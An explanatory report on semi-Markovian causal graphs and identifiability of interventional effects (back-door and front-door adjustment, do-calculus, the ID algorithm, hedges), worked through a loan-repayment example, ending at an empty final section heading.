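# Semi-Markovian causal graphs: hidden common causes and the causal explanation of model predictions

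## What is a semi-Markovian causal graph?

A causal graph is a diagram in which each point stands for a variable, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable is a direct cause of the second. Because nobody measures every cause that matters, a semi-Markovian causal graph can also contain two-headed arrows, each marking a pair of measured variables that share an unmeasured cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and his collaborators developed these graphs from about 1990 onwards, largely to work out when data from observing a system can be used to predict the effects of intervening in it.

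Suppose a lender uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay a loan, based on their income and savings. Family background affects both inputs because well-off parents help their children get better-paid jobs and also give them money. The lender has no record of anyone's family background. Income and savings are correlated in the lender's data both because people who earn more can save more and because people from well-off families tend to have more of each. The lender can't tell from the income and savings data alone how much each reason contributes.

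### Equations, arrows and interventions

Behind the graph stands a structural causal model: a set of equations, one per measured variable, giving its value from its direct causes and some unmeasured inputs, together with a probability distribution over those inputs. For the lender the equations might be

- income = f₁(B, U₁)
- savings = f₂(income, B, U₂)
- repayment = f₃(income, savings, U₃)

where B is family background and each U collects whatever else (luck, health, a generous employer) moves that one variable. Once the unmeasured inputs have values, solving the equations from top to bottom gives everything else. This works because no variable feeds back into its own causes, which is what "acyclic" means.

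The graph has an arrow from one measured variable to another if the first appears in the equation for the second. Here the arrows are income → savings, income → repayment and savings → repayment. The graph does not record the shapes of the functions. As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, the knowledge in such a graph is in the missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow from savings to income, for example, is a claim that adding money to someone's savings account would not change their pay.

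An intervention, written do(x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Under do(income = 50,000), the first line of the lender's model becomes "income = 50,000", so family background no longer affects income, though it still affects savings. In the graph, every edge with an arrowhead at income disappears.

Observing that X equals x and setting X to x can give opposite answers. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example with a drug, hypertension as a symptom, and survival. A quarter of the population has an unmeasured natural resistance to the disease. Of the resistant people, 95% have hypertension, and none of the others do. Doctors prescribe the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of those without. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant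 patients and 30% of the others survive.

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survival among patients who happened to be in this group | 74% | 32% |
| Survival if everyone were put in this group | 25% | 40% |

Someone relying only on observation would recommend the drug, but would withdraw it after running a trial. The 74% is just the share of resistant people among those the doctors treated. When everyone is made to take the drug, that share falls to the population's 25%, and survival falls too.

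A causal explanation of a prediction describes how the model's output would change if some variable in the world were set to another value and this had its usual effects, including effects on the model's other inputs. For example, raising a loan applicant's income would also change their savings, so the resulting prediction would generally differ from the one the lender would get by editing only the income field.

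### The two-headed arrow

A structural causal model is Markovian when the unmeasured inputs to different equations are independent of one another. The lender's model is not Markovian, because B enters two equations. The graph shows this with a bidirected edge, income ↔ savings. A bidirected edge connects two measured variables whenever their equations share an unmeasured input or have correlated unmeasured inputs.

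A bidirected edge allows two variables to be associated without implying that either affects the other. Bareinboim and colleagues show why it is needed with a game in which someone rolls two dice and reports only their sum X and their difference Y. The chance that the difference is zero is 1/6, but an observer who learns that the sum is 2 knows that both dice show 1, so the difference is certainly zero. A graph with no edge between X and Y would be wrong because it would make them independent. An arrow from X to Y would also be wrong, because misreporting the sum as 2 does not change the dice, and the chance of a zero difference stays at 1/6. An arrow from Y to X fails for the same reason. An arrow and a bidirected edge can also join the same pair, as they do for income and savings.

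Definitions of "semi-Markovian" vary. This report follows Bareinboim and colleagues, who apply the term to models with or without shared unmeasured inputs, so a Markovian graph is a special case. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues) reserves it for graphs with at least one bidirected edge. *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) is stricter still, requiring each hidden variable to have no causes of its own and exactly two measured effects.

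The distinction matters because in a Markovian graph the effect of every intervention is identifiable, meaning it can be computed from observational data and the graph alone. With bidirected edges, this is no longer guaranteed. Leaving out a bidirected edge is also an assumption, and often a stronger one than leaving out an arrow, because it rules out every hidden common cause of the two variables, including those nobody has thought of. Jeong and colleagues remark that the assumption of no unobserved confounding rarely holds in practice.

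### From hidden variables to bidirected edges

An analyst usually starts with a graph that includes hidden variables and wants one over only the measured variables. Latent projection is the procedure for producing it. Suppose the lender's economist finds the first sketch too simple and thinks income affects savings and repayment through the money left over at the end of the month, M, which nobody records either. The graph then has five variables, two of them hidden, and six arrows: B → income, B → savings, income → M, M → savings, M → repayment and savings → repayment.

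The economist removes the hidden variables one at a time, and draws an edge for each pattern that ran through them.

| Variable removed | Pattern | Edge to draw |
|---|---|---|
| M | income → M → savings | income → savings |
| M | income → M → repayment | income → repayment |
| M | savings ← M → repayment | savings ↔ repayment |
| B | income ← B → savings | income ↔ savings |

The original arrow savings → repayment stays, so the graph has three arrows and two bidirected edges over three measured variables. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) lists one more pattern, in which a ↔ u → b becomes a ↔ b. It can occur when an earlier removal has left a bidirected edge at the hidden variable u. Removing B before M gives the same final graph.

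Tian and Pearl state the procedure for all hidden variables at once. It keeps the edges between measured variables. For measured variables X and Y, it adds X → Y if a chain of arrows runs from X to Y through hidden variables only. It adds X ↔ Y if some hidden variable has chains of arrows to both X and Y, each running through hidden variables only.

A hidden common cause can itself be an effect of a measured variable, as M is of income. M has its own equation, M = g(income, U_M), where U_M might be an unexpected bill. Substituting g(income, U_M) for M wherever M appears puts the background factor U_M in the equations for both savings and repayment, which is why the graph has the edge savings ↔ repayment. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) shows that this kind of substitution preserves the remaining variables' interventional distributions and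 their counterfactual distributions, which describe what would have happened to the same individual had a variable been different.

### Blocked and open paths

An analyst can also use the graph to work out which associations to expect in the data. A path is any sequence of edges connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A variable in the middle of a path is a collider if the edges on both sides have arrowheads pointing to it. For example, savings is a collider on the path income → savings ↔ repayment.

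Now choose a set of variables to condition on, which means comparing only cases that agree on them. The set blocks a path in either of two situations:

- the set contains a variable on the path that is not a collider;
- the path has a collider, and the set contains neither that collider nor anything downstream of it.

A path that is not blocked is open. If a set of variables blocks every path between two other variables, the graph implies that those two are independent given the set. This condition is called d-separation, or m-separation in graphs with bidirected edges.

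In the lender's reduced graph, conditioning on income blocks the path savings ← income → repayment. Nothing blocks savings ↔ repayment, because that path has no variable in the middle to condition on. The path income → savings ↔ repayment is blocked unless we condition on savings, which opens it. Among applicants with equal savings, low earners have probably had fewer unexpected bills than high earners, which also helps them repay. Conditioning on more variables can therefore create an association between income and repayment that isn't an effect of income.

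Open paths that begin with an arrowhead at X are called back-door paths. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) uses the term for the paths by which X and Y can be associated without X affecting Y. In the drug example, the back-door path drug ← hypertension ↔ survival produced the misleading 74%. Conditioning on hypertension blocks this path.

### What projection keeps and what it loses

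Projection keeps all of these separations. Richardson, Evans and colleagues (2017) state in *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* that a set of measured variables separates two others in the full graph exactly when it separates them in the reduced one. Tian and Pearl state that the reduced graph also has the same ancestors and descendants among the measured variables, and the same confounded components (groups of variables linked by bidirected edges).

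The reduced graph also keeps some subtler constraints. Richardson and colleagues take a graph with arrows X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄ and X₁ → X₃, plus a hidden cause X₀ of X₂ and X₄. This graph implies no conditional independence among the four measured variables, but it does require that the sum over x₂ of P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) · P(x₂ | x₁) be the same for every value of x₁. Causally, this means that if someone set X₃, X₁ would carry no information about X₄. Data can violate this constraint, and the reduced graph, which replaces X₀ with X₂ ↔ X₄, still implies it.

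Researchers took longer to settle whether projection also preserves the answers to causal questions. Huang and Valtorta (2008), in *On the completeness of an identifiability algorithm for semi-Markovian models*, believed that it did but knew of no formal proof. Evans (2014), in *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks*, proved that intervening and projecting give the same graph in either order, though for a richer type of graph than the usual one. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) treats it as established that projection is consistent with respect to identifiability.

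Evans wanted richer graphs because pairwise edges don't show whether several variables share a single hidden cause. Suppose the lender also records each applicant's postcode, which family background influences too. Projection represents this one hidden cause as three pairwise edges: income ↔ savings, savings ↔ postcode, and income ↔ postcode. Three unrelated hidden causes, each acting on one pair, would produce the same graph.

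The two situations can in principle be distinguished from data. Suppose three yes-or-no variables always agree, and are all 1 half the time and all 0 the other half. A single hidden coin toss that all three copy can produce this pattern, but three independent causes, each shared by one pair, cannot. If the first variable always equals the second, the cause they share must fully determine the first variable's value, because nothing else affects both. By the same reasoning, the cause that the first shares with the third must also fully determine it. But these two causes are independent, and a variable that each of them fully determines must be constant. The first variable is not constant, since it is 1 only half the time.

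Evans's remedy is a single edge that joins all three variables. Bareinboim and colleagues, like most of the work on explanation, use only pairwise edges. Their graphs still show the right conditional independences, but lose a set of inequalities that the probabilities of the measured variables would have to satisfy.

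## Why can data fail to reveal the effect of an intervention?

The effect of X on Y is identifiable if the causal graph and the observational distribution together fix its value, whatever the underlying equations are. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, requires that P(y | do(x)) be uniquely computable from any distribution of the measured variables that fits the graph and gives every combination of values a positive probability. Tian and Pearl (2002), in *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects*, require that any two models with the same graph and the same observational distribution also give the same P(y | do(x)).

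The condition on positive probabilities excludes cases where we can't determine an effect simply because some combinations of values never occur. If doctors never gave a drug to patients without hypertension, hospital records would contain no information about how those patients respond to it.

### Deleting a factor

Suppose for a moment that the lender does record family background, and that no two variables share any other hidden cause. The graph is then Markovian. In a Markovian graph the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor per variable, namely the probability of that variable given its direct causes. With b for family background, i for income, s for savings and r for repayment, this gives

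P(b, i, s, r) = P(b) · P(i | b) · P(s | i, b) · P(r | i, s)

Each factor describes one mechanism. Setting everyone's income replaces the mechanism for income and no other, so P(i | b) drops out and the remaining factors stay, with i fixed at the chosen value:

P(b, s, r | do(i)) = P(b) · P(s | i, b) · P(r | i, s)

This is called truncated factorisation. The lender can estimate every factor on the right-hand side from its records, so the effect is identifiable. The same deletion works for any set of variables in any Markovian graph, so every effect in such a graph is identifiable. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace the formula to a 1986 paper by Robins, who called it the g-formula. Other researchers later discovered it independently.

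The lender gets the probability of repayment under the intervention by summing the product over all values of b and s. The sum for people who happen to earn i is the same except that it has P(b | i) in place of P(b). This is because high earners come disproportionately from well-off families, whereas giving everyone the same income doesn't change the mix of families.

The lender doesn't need to measure all of these variables. Pearl shows in *Causal inference in statistics* that, in a Markovian graph of any size, measuring X, Y and the direct causes of X is enough to find the effect of X on Y. Here, those variables are income, repayment and family background.

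Now take family background out of the records again. The lender can observe only the sum over its values:

P(i, s, r) = P(r | i, s) · Σ_b P(b) · P(i | b) · P(s | i, b)

The factor that the intervention deletes, P(i | b), is now inside the sum. The sum of a set of products does not generally determine what the sum would be with one factor removed from each product. In some graphs the intervention's effect can still be computed from the data, and in others it provably cannot.

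### The bow graph

The smallest graph in which the effect of X on Y is not identifiable has only these two variables, joined by an arrow X → Y and a bidirected edge X ↔ Y. It is usually called the bow graph. Income and savings form one in the lender's graph.

Two models are enough to prove that data can fail to reveal the effect of an intervention. Let U and E be independent standard normal variables (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 1), and let X = U in both models.

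- Model 1: Y = X − U + E
- Model 2: Y = E

In model 1, X always equals U, so the first two terms cancel and Y equals E. Both models therefore produce the same data, in which X and Y are independent standard normal variables. But do(x) sets X to x regardless of U. Y then equals x − U + E in model 1, with mean x, but still equals E in model 2, with mean 0.

For the lender, let X and Y be income and savings, each measured from its average. In model 1, people save every extra pound they earn, but the family background that raises their pay also lowers their savings by the same amount, perhaps because people with well-off parents expect an inheritance. In model 2, neither income nor family background affects savings. Model 2 still fits the graph because an edge only allows for an influence. The lender sees no correlation in either case.

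The two models have the same graph and observational distribution, so any method that uses only these must give the same answer for both. Because the models differ in the effect of the intervention, that answer is wrong for at least one of them. Shpitser and Pearl describe constructing such a pair as the conventional way to prove that an effect is not identifiable.

Data can also fail to reveal the effect of an intervention when X and Y are correlated. *Beyond the back-door*, by Plečko, Bradač and colleagues, uses linear models in which Y = αX plus a disturbance, and the correlation between X and Y is 0.5. One model has no causal effect (α = 0) and disturbances with a correlation of 0.5. The other has α = 1 and disturbances with a correlation of −0.5. Again the two models produce identical data, but the mean of Y under do(x) is 0 in the first and x in the second. Pearl explains that if X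 has variance 1, the covariance of X and Y equals the causal slope plus the covariance of the disturbances, so the data determine only the sum of these two terms.

Data can also fail to put any limit on the effect. For any number b, the equation Y = b(X − U) + E produces the same data as models 1 and 2, but the mean of Y under do(x) is bx. With other kinds of variables, such as yes-or-no variables, data can at least limit a non-identifiable effect to a range.

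The problem also affects explanations of predictions. The lender may know its model's formula exactly and still not know how a pay rise would change an applicant's score, because it doesn't know how the rise would affect their savings. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, therefore treat identifiability as something to check before computing explanations that average over many hypothetical interventions.

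Stronger assumptions can make the effect in a bow graph identifiable. Suppose the effect is linear, so that Y = bX + U, and the analyst also has a variable Z that influences X, is independent of U, and affects Y only through X. In a drug trial where some patients don't comply, Z could be the random assignment and X the dose a patient actually takes. If assignment to the drug raises the average dose by half a unit and the average outcome by one point, then b must be 2. Pearl points out that this calculation needs the linear form, and that adding Z to a bow graph does not in general make the effect identifiable. Wang and colleagues note that assuming the effect is sufficiently uniform across people can also be enough. "Not identifiable" therefore means not identifiable from the graph alone, and an analyst who can defend a further assumption may still be able to identify the effect.

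### Back-door adjustment

In the drug example, we can still estimate the effect of the intervention from the data despite the hidden common cause (natural resistance), because doctors record hypertension and conditioning on it blocks the only back-door path.

A set of measured variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion for the effect of X on Y if it meets two conditions:

- Z contains nothing downstream of X;
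- Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

The effect is then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

In words, the analyst compares patients within each group defined by Z, then averages the results using each group's share of the whole population. For the drug, this gives:

| | Share of all patients | Share of patients who took the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
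| With hypertension | 23.75% | 73.7% | 100% | 70% |
| Without hypertension | 76.25% | 26.3% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

Weighting each group's survival rate with the drug by that group's share of the patients who took it gives the misleading 74%. Weighting by the group's share of all patients instead gives 25% survival with the drug and 40% without it. Both figures match what a trial would find, and calculating them doesn't require measuring resistance.

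The first condition prevents an analyst from removing part of the effect. If the lender compared only applicants with equal savings, it would miss the part of income's effect on repayment that passes through savings.

The second condition does not justify adjusting for everything that comes before X. Suppose an applicant's postcode shares one hidden cause with income and another, unrelated one with repayment. Postcode is then a collider on the path income ↔ postcode ↔ repayment, and adjusting for it opens this path, which was previously blocked. For this reason, Pearl warns against the common practice of conditioning on as many prior measurements as possible.

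### The front-door graph

Back-door adjustment can't identify the effect of X on Y when the two share a hidden cause, because no measured variable can block the path X ↔ Y. The effect is sometimes still identifiable, as in the front-door graph (X → M → Y and X ↔ Y), where X affects Y only through a measured variable M.

Pearl illustrates it with smoking (X), tar in the lungs (M) and lung cancer (Y), where a hidden genotype might both create a craving for nicotine and cause cancer. Take some invented figures. Half the population smokes. Of the smokers, 80% have heavy tar deposits, against 20% of the non-smokers. The probability of cancer is:

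| | Light tar | Heavy tar |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Smokers | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Among smokers, the overall rate is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66. Among non-smokers, it is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14. The observed difference is 0.52.

The causal difference takes three steps.

1. Find the effect of smoking on tar. The only back-door path, smoking ↔ cancer ← tar, has a collider at cancer and is already blocked. The observed shares are therefore causal: making everyone smoke would give 80% of people heavy tar, and making nobody smoke would give 20%.
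2. Find the effect of tar on cancer. Here the back-door path is tar ← smoking ↔ cancer, and adjusting for smoking blocks it. Half the population smokes, so the cancer rate would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 if everyone had light tar, and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5 if everyone had heavy tar.
3. Combine the two. If everyone smoked, the rate would be 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46. If nobody did, it would be 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34.

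The causal difference is 0.12, less than a quarter of the observed one. As a single formula, with x′ running over both values of smoking, the calculation is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) · P(x′)

The other 0.40 is in the table, where smokers have a cancer rate 0.40 higher than non-smokers with the same amount of tar. In the graph, smoking causes cancer only through tar, so the genotype must account for that whole gap.

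A different graph would give a different answer from the same figures. Suppose there is no such genotype, and smoking also causes cancer directly. That graph is Markovian and smoking has no causes in it, so the effect is the full 0.52. Both graphs can reproduce the figures perfectly, so choosing between 0.12 and 0.52 requires knowledge about smoking and tar.

Critics doubt that researchers will often have such knowledge. Plečko and colleagues cite an objection by the statistician David Cox and a co-author that a hidden cause of both X and Y will probably affect M directly too, and similar doubts from the economist Guido Imbens. They also drew random causal graphs from several families and picked X and Y at random in each. In most of the families, back-door adjustment covered more than 85% of the identifiable cases. That count includes pairs where the effect is trivially zero because X has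 no causal path to Y, and random graphs are not a sample of the problems researchers face. The result is still consistent with their observation that few applied studies go beyond back-door adjustment. The front-door graph matters mainly as proof that an effect can sometimes be identified even when X and Y have a hidden common cause. A general algorithm can determine whether the effect is identifiable in any given graph.

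### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Sampling error is the gap between an estimate and the value it would approach with unlimited data. Non-identifiability is a different problem because it remains even with unlimited data.

Under either of the first two bow models, a sample of 100 applicants could easily show a correlation of 0.1 between income and savings by chance. A sample of a million would almost certainly show one within 0.003 of zero. The lender would know the correlation very precisely but would have learned nothing more about whether a pay rise increases savings, since both models predict a correlation of zero. A confidence interval would not reveal this problem, because it reflects only sampling error and would narrow, as the sample grew, around a number that may not be the effect.

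In the front-door example, by contrast, a small study might estimate the 0.12 poorly, and a larger one would estimate it better. Pearl treats estimation as a separate stage. Identification analysis assumes a sample so large that chance no longer matters, and confidence intervals come afterwards. Better statistical methods help only with estimation. Propensity scores, for example, summarise how likely each person was to receive a treatment given their recorded characteristics. They are an efficient way to estimate the back-door formula, but Pearl stresses that they can't be expected to reduce bias if those characteristics fail the back-door criterion.

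A different kind of information would help the lender, such as records of family background or results from an experiment in which an employer raised pay at random. If everyone in the experiment received one extra unit of income, average savings would rise by one unit under model 1 and would not change under model 2.

Sometimes researchers can't control a variable directly but can control something that influences it. In Pearl's example, they want to know the effect of cholesterol on heart disease, but people's diets are easier to control than their cholesterol levels. A diet experiment can replace a cholesterol experiment if diet affects the heart only through cholesterol and if cholesterol and heart disease share no hidden cause. If they do share one, researchers would also need to measure a variable that lies between cholesterol and heart disease, as tar does between smoking and cancer.

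## How can one tell from the graph whether an effect is identifiable?

Some effects are identifiable even when neither back-door nor front-door adjustment works. Suppose the lender records four things about each applicant: school grades (W), whether they have a degree (Z), income (X) and repayment (Y). Each affects the next, which gives the chain W → Z → X → Y. The graph also has two hidden common causes. Well-off parents pay for tutors and later help their children find good jobs, which gives W ↔ X. Conscientious people get better grades and are more likely to repay, which gives W ↔ Y.

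The lender wants to know the effect of income (X) on repayment (Y). Two back-door paths connect them, X ← Z ← W ↔ Y and X ↔ W ↔ Y, where W is grades and Z is the degree. Conditioning on grades or on the degree blocks the first path. But grades are a collider on the second path, and the degree is downstream of grades, so conditioning on either one opens it. Front-door adjustment doesn't work either, because no measured variable lies between income and repayment. Plečko and colleagues call this the napkin graph. The effect is still identifiable, and general methods can show this.

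### The three rules of do-calculus

Pearl's do-calculus (1995) consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(). An effect is identifiable if these rules, together with ordinary probability algebra, can remove every do() from its expression.

In the rules below, A is a set of variables already under intervention, C is a set of variables the analyst has observed, and B is the set whose role changes. A and C can be empty. Each rule holds if A and C together separate Y from B after certain edges are removed from the graph.

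- Rule 1 (dropping an observation): P(y | do(a), b, c) = P(y | do(a), c). To check it, delete every edge with an arrowhead at A. In words, B carries no further information about Y.
- Rule 2 (exchanging an intervention for an observation): P(y | do(a), do(b), c) = P(y | do(a), b, c). Delete every edge with an arrowhead at A and every arrow out of B. In words, seeing b is as good as setting it, because no back-door path from B to Y is open.
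- Rule 3 (dropping an intervention): P(y | do(a), do(b), c) = P(y | do(a), c). Delete every edge with an arrowhead at A or B. In words, setting B makes no difference to Y.

Rule 3 has an exception for any member of B that still affects something in C after the edges into A are removed. The edges into that member stay, because conditioning on an effect of B can open paths that run into B.

Huang and Valtorta point out in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) that rule 1 is redundant, because whenever its condition holds, rule 2 can turn the observation into an intervention and rule 3 can then drop it.

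In the napkin graph, rule 3, used in reverse, gives P(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(z), do(x)). A degree affects repayment only through income, so once income is set, setting the degree has no further effect on repayment. Rule 2 then gives P(y | do(z), do(x)) = P(y | do(z), x), because setting the degree removes the arrow from grades to degree, and the only remaining back-door path, X ↔ W ↔ Y, is blocked at grades (W).

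Knowing which steps to try is the hard part. The first step here adds an intervention that isn't in the original question, which seems to lead away from the answer. Shpitser and Pearl consider it a drawback of algebraic methods that the user has to come up with a proof strategy for each new problem. Because of this, someone who finds no derivation can't tell whether one exists.

### Confounded components

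A more systematic approach first groups the variables into confounded components. Two variables belong to the same component if they are connected by a path consisting only of bidirected edges. The napkin graph has two components, {W, X, Y} and {Z}.

Write u₁ for the parents' wealth and u₂ for conscientiousness. The observational distribution is then

P(w, z, x, y) = P(z | w) · Σ_u₁,u₂ P(u₁) · P(u₂) · P(w | u₁, u₂) · P(x | z, u₁) · P(y | x, u₂)

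The factor for Z sits outside the sum because no hidden common cause affects it. Tian and Pearl show that the observational distribution of any semi-Markovian graph splits in this way, into a product with one factor per confounded component. The factor for a set C, written Q[C], is the distribution of C when an intervention sets all the other measured variables. Here the split is

P(w, z, x, y) = Q[{Z}] · Q[{W, X, Y}]

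The factor of every confounded component is identifiable. To compute it, list all the variables with causes before effects. Then take the probability of each member of the component given everything earlier in the list, and multiply:

- Q[{Z}] = P(z | w)
- Q[{W, X, Y}] = P(w) · P(x | w, z) · P(y | w, z, x)

The lender's records therefore reveal how grades, income and repayment would be distributed if someone assigned degrees by intervention.

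Every effect can be written in terms of these factors. Let D contain Y and all the variables that still affect Y when X is removed from the graph. The effect of X on Y is Q[D] summed over the members of D other than Y, and *Causal Effect Identification in a Sub-Population with Latent Variables* (2024) states that it is identifiable exactly when Q[D] is. In the napkin graph, D contains only repayment, so the effect is identifiable exactly when the lender can compute Q[{Y}] from Q[{W, X, Y}].

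### A test for a single variable

Tian and Pearl also give a simple test for interventions on a single variable X. The effect of X on all the other variables together is identifiable exactly when no path of bidirected edges connects X to any of its children, the variables that X has arrows into.

The reason is that an intervention on X deletes a factor inside the sum for X's confounded component. If none of X's children are in the component, x appears in no other factor there. Summing the component's Q-factor over x then removes that factor, because X's probabilities sum to 1. If a child is in the component, its factor also depends on x, and summing over x mixes the two factors together.

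When the test succeeds, the effect is

P(all other variables | do(x)) = (P(v) / Q[C]) · Σ_x′ Q[C]

where v stands for all the measured variables, C is the component containing X, and x′ runs over the values of X. The front-door graph passes because X's only child, the variable in the middle, has no bidirected edges.

The test also covers graphs where X affects the outcome directly. One of Tian and Pearl's examples has the chain X → Z₁ → Z₂ → Y, extra arrows from X and Z₁ to Y, and the bidirected edges X ↔ Z₂ and Z₁ ↔ Y. The children of X are Z₁ and Y, but its component is {X, Z₂}, so the effect is identifiable:

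P(z₁, z₂, y | do(x)) = P(y | x, z₁, z₂) · P(z₁ | x) · Σ_x′ P(z₂ | x′, z₁) · P(x′)

An analyst interested in a single outcome can first discard every variable that doesn't affect it, then apply the test to what remains. Suppose income and holiday spending share a hidden cause, and income also affects holiday spending. The effect of income on spending is then not identifiable, but this doesn't prevent the analyst from identifying the effect of income on repayment if spending doesn't affect repayment.

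Tian and Pearl conclude from this version that an analyst should worry less about back-door paths between X and the outcome than about those between X and its children that lie on directed paths to the outcome. Measuring an intermediate variable can therefore make an effect identifiable.

For a single outcome, an effect that passes the test is identifiable, but one that fails may be too. The napkin graph fails the test because the path X ↔ W ↔ Y connects income to its child, repayment, and grades affect repayment. The lender can't identify the joint effect of income on grades, degree and repayment, but it can identify the effect on repayment alone.

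### The ID algorithm

The ID algorithm determines whether an effect is identifiable in every case, including interventions on several variables. It takes a query P(y | do(x)), a distribution and a graph, and goes through seven lines in order. Here, an ancestor of Y is Y itself or any variable with a chain of arrows leading to Y.

1. If the query contains no intervention, sum the distribution over everything except Y and stop.
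2. If some variables are not ancestors of Y, drop them and start again.
3. If some variables outside X can't affect Y once X is set, add them to the intervention and start again.
4. Look at the variables that are not under intervention. If they form several confounded components, solve for each one separately, multiply the answers, and sum over everything except Y. If they form a single component, call it S and go on.
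5. If the whole graph is one confounded component, report failure.
6. If S is a confounded component of the whole graph, compute its Q-factor, sum over everything except Y, and stop.
7. Otherwise S lies inside a larger component. Keep only that component, use its Q-factor as the new distribution, and start again.

On the napkin graph with the query P(y | do(x)), the algorithm makes four passes.

In the first pass, lines 1 and 2 change nothing, because there is an intervention and all four variables are ancestors of repayment. Line 3 applies because grades and degree can't affect repayment once income is set, so the query becomes P(y | do(w, z, x)), where w and z can take any values.

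In the second pass, repayment is the only variable not under intervention, so S is {Y}. Line 5 doesn't apply because the graph has two components, and line 6 doesn't apply because {Y} is not one of them. Line 7 keeps the component {W, X, Y}, with the edges X → Y, W ↔ X and W ↔ Y. The new distribution is that component's Q-factor, P(w) · P(x | w, z) · P(y | w, z, x), with z fixed.

In the third pass, grades are no longer an ancestor of repayment, because their only path to it ran through the degree. Line 2 removes them by summing over w, which leaves Σ_w P(w) · P(x, y | w, z). Removing grades also removes both bidirected edges.

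In the fourth pass, the graph is just X → Y. Now {Y} is a component, so line 6 returns the probability of y given x in the current distribution:

P(y | do(x)) = [Σ_w P(x, y | w, z) · P(w)] / [Σ_w P(x | w, z) · P(w)]

Adjusting for grades blocks every back-door path from the degree, so the sum in the numerator is the probability of seeing both x and y if degrees were assigned by intervention. The sum in the denominator is the probability of seeing x under the same intervention. Their ratio is P(y | do(z), x), the same expression that the two do-calculus steps produced.

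To illustrate the formula, suppose a quarter of applicants have good grades. Of these, 80% have a degree, compared with 20% of the other applicants.

| Degree | Grades | Share with a high income | Share with a high income who also repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Good | 90% | 81% |
| Yes | Other | 70% | 33% |
| No | Good | 40% | 36% |
| No | Other | 20% | 8% |

Both shares are out of all applicants in the row. Using the rows with a degree, the formula gives

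(0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.33) / (0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.70) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60

60% of applicants would repay if everyone had a high income. Among applicants who actually have a high income, 65% repay. Adjusting for grades overcorrects and gives 55%.

The rows without a degree give 0.15 / 0.25, which is also 0.60. The two answers have to agree, because line 3 allowed z to take any value. If they differed by more than chance could explain, the lender would know that its graph was wrong.

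*When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) describes a newer version that is easier to run by hand. One checks whether Q[{Y}] is identifiable by trying to "fix" all the other variables, one at a time. A variable is fixable if no variable downstream of it is also linked to it by a path of bidirected edges. Fixing a variable deletes every edge with an arrowhead at it. In the napkin graph, the degree is fixable immediately because it has no bidirected edges. Fixing it deletes the arrow from grades to degree, so grades have nothing downstream and are fixable too. Fixing grades deletes both bidirected edges, which makes income fixable.

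The analyst never has to backtrack, because fixing a variable only removes edges and so can't make another variable unfixable. If D contains several confounded components, the analyst repeats the procedure for each.

### Hedges

When the ID algorithm fails, the graph contains a pattern called a hedge. A hedge for P(y | do(x)) is a pair of sets of variables, one inside the other, that meets these conditions:

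- the larger set contains at least one variable from X, and the smaller set contains none;
- within each set, paths of bidirected edges link all the members;
- within each set, chains of arrows lead from every member to the same final variables, called the roots;
- the roots are ancestors of Y along routes that avoid X.

In the bow graph, the smaller set is {Y} and the larger is {X, Y}. Definitions in the literature differ in detail, as *Causal Effect Identification in a Sub-Population with Latent Variables* notes. The conditions above follow Shpitser.

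One more hidden cause can create a hedge in the napkin graph. If a supportive teacher both improves people's grades and helps them get into university, the graph gains the edge W ↔ Z. All four variables then form one confounded component, and the ID algorithm fails at line 5 in its second pass. The hedge consists of {Y} and {W, Z, X, Y}, and its only root is Y, repayment.

Shpitser and Pearl prove that a hedge blocks identification by constructing two models that produce the same data. For the lender, let each of the three hidden causes be a fair coin that shows 0 or 1. In the first model, every measured variable equals 1 if an odd number of its direct causes, including hidden ones, equal 1, and 0 otherwise. A coin that reaches a variable by two routes therefore cancels out. Conscientiousness reaches repayment both directly and through grades, degree and income, so it cancels at repayment.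 The other two coins have already cancelled earlier in the chain, so repayment always equals 0.

In the second model, grades, degree and income work as before, but repayment is set to 0 whatever the values of its causes. In both models, repayment then flips at random one time in ten, so that every combination of values can occur.

The two models now produce identical data: grades, degree and income look like three independent coin tosses, and repayment equals 1 in 10% of cases whatever their values. But setting income cuts one of the two routes from conscientiousness to repayment. The coin then no longer cancels out in the first model, so repayment equals 1 half the time, while in the second model it still equals 1 in 10% of cases.

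The same construction works for any hedge. Bidirected edges connect the whole of the larger set, so setting X always cuts exactly one of the two routes from at least one coin.

A hedge also shows an analyst which hidden causes prevent the effect from being identified. According to *What Should We Measure Next?* (2026), a paper on finding changes to a graph that would make an effect identifiable, when the algorithm fails it returns a pair of graphs from which the analyst can construct a hedge, rather than the hedge itself.

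### Completeness and a correction

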